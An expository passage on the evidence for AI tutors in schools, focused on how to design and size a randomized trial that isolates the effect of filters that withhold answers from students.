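*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found strong causal evidence in only 20 of more than 800 papers and concluded that tools with guardrails "show more promise" than general-purpose ones. The Turkish trial supports this, but guarded tools usually come with other improvements, such as course materials, better prompts or extra training. To measure the effect of withholding answers, researchers would have to give two groups the same tutor, with the same model, problems and teachers' notes, turn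 the filter off for one group, and then test both groups without the tutor some weeks later.

None of the trials above did this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial at TU Munich that came fairly close. In the trial, 452 programming students did a 90-minute Java exercise, with some randomly assigned to use Iris, a tutor that guides students, and some to use unrestricted ChatGPT. But Iris and ChatGPT are different products, so a difference in results could come from more than whether the tutor withheld answers. The experiment by Asher and colleagues had a similar limitation, because only the participants whose tutor withheld answers had a conversation.

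The missing trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

students. On the Turkish exam, the gap between GPT Tutor and GPT Base was 5 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations, which would take some 480 students per group. Assigning whole classes instead of individual students would raise that number, while accounting for earlier grades would lower it.

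A filter's effect could easily be smaller than that, because it changes only some of the replies. If it affected the learning of one student in five by 0.2 standard deviations, the average difference would be 0.04, and each group would need about 9,800 students. Researchers could reduce that number by choosing a tutor model that often leaks without the filter, or exercises on which many students ask for answers. But they would then be testing the filter where it is most likely to help, and the result might not apply to a model that seldom leaks.

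The average would also combine the benefit of stopping leaks with the harm of stopping useful help. Kadir's filters lowered rated helpfulness, but nobody knows whether such a drop reduces what students learn. To find out, the software could run the filter for the unfiltered group too, but only record which replies it would have stopped. Researchers could then compare how the two groups did on later test problems similar to those where the filter acted or would have acted. People would still need to label a sample of those replies as leaks or legitimate help, since the judge models that now do this miss too many.

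Pisan's planned study, with its delayed test, would help answer this question if the comparison group used the same tutor with its help limit and filters turned off. If that group has no tutor, a good result would show that the whole system helps, but not whether withholding answers is the reason.
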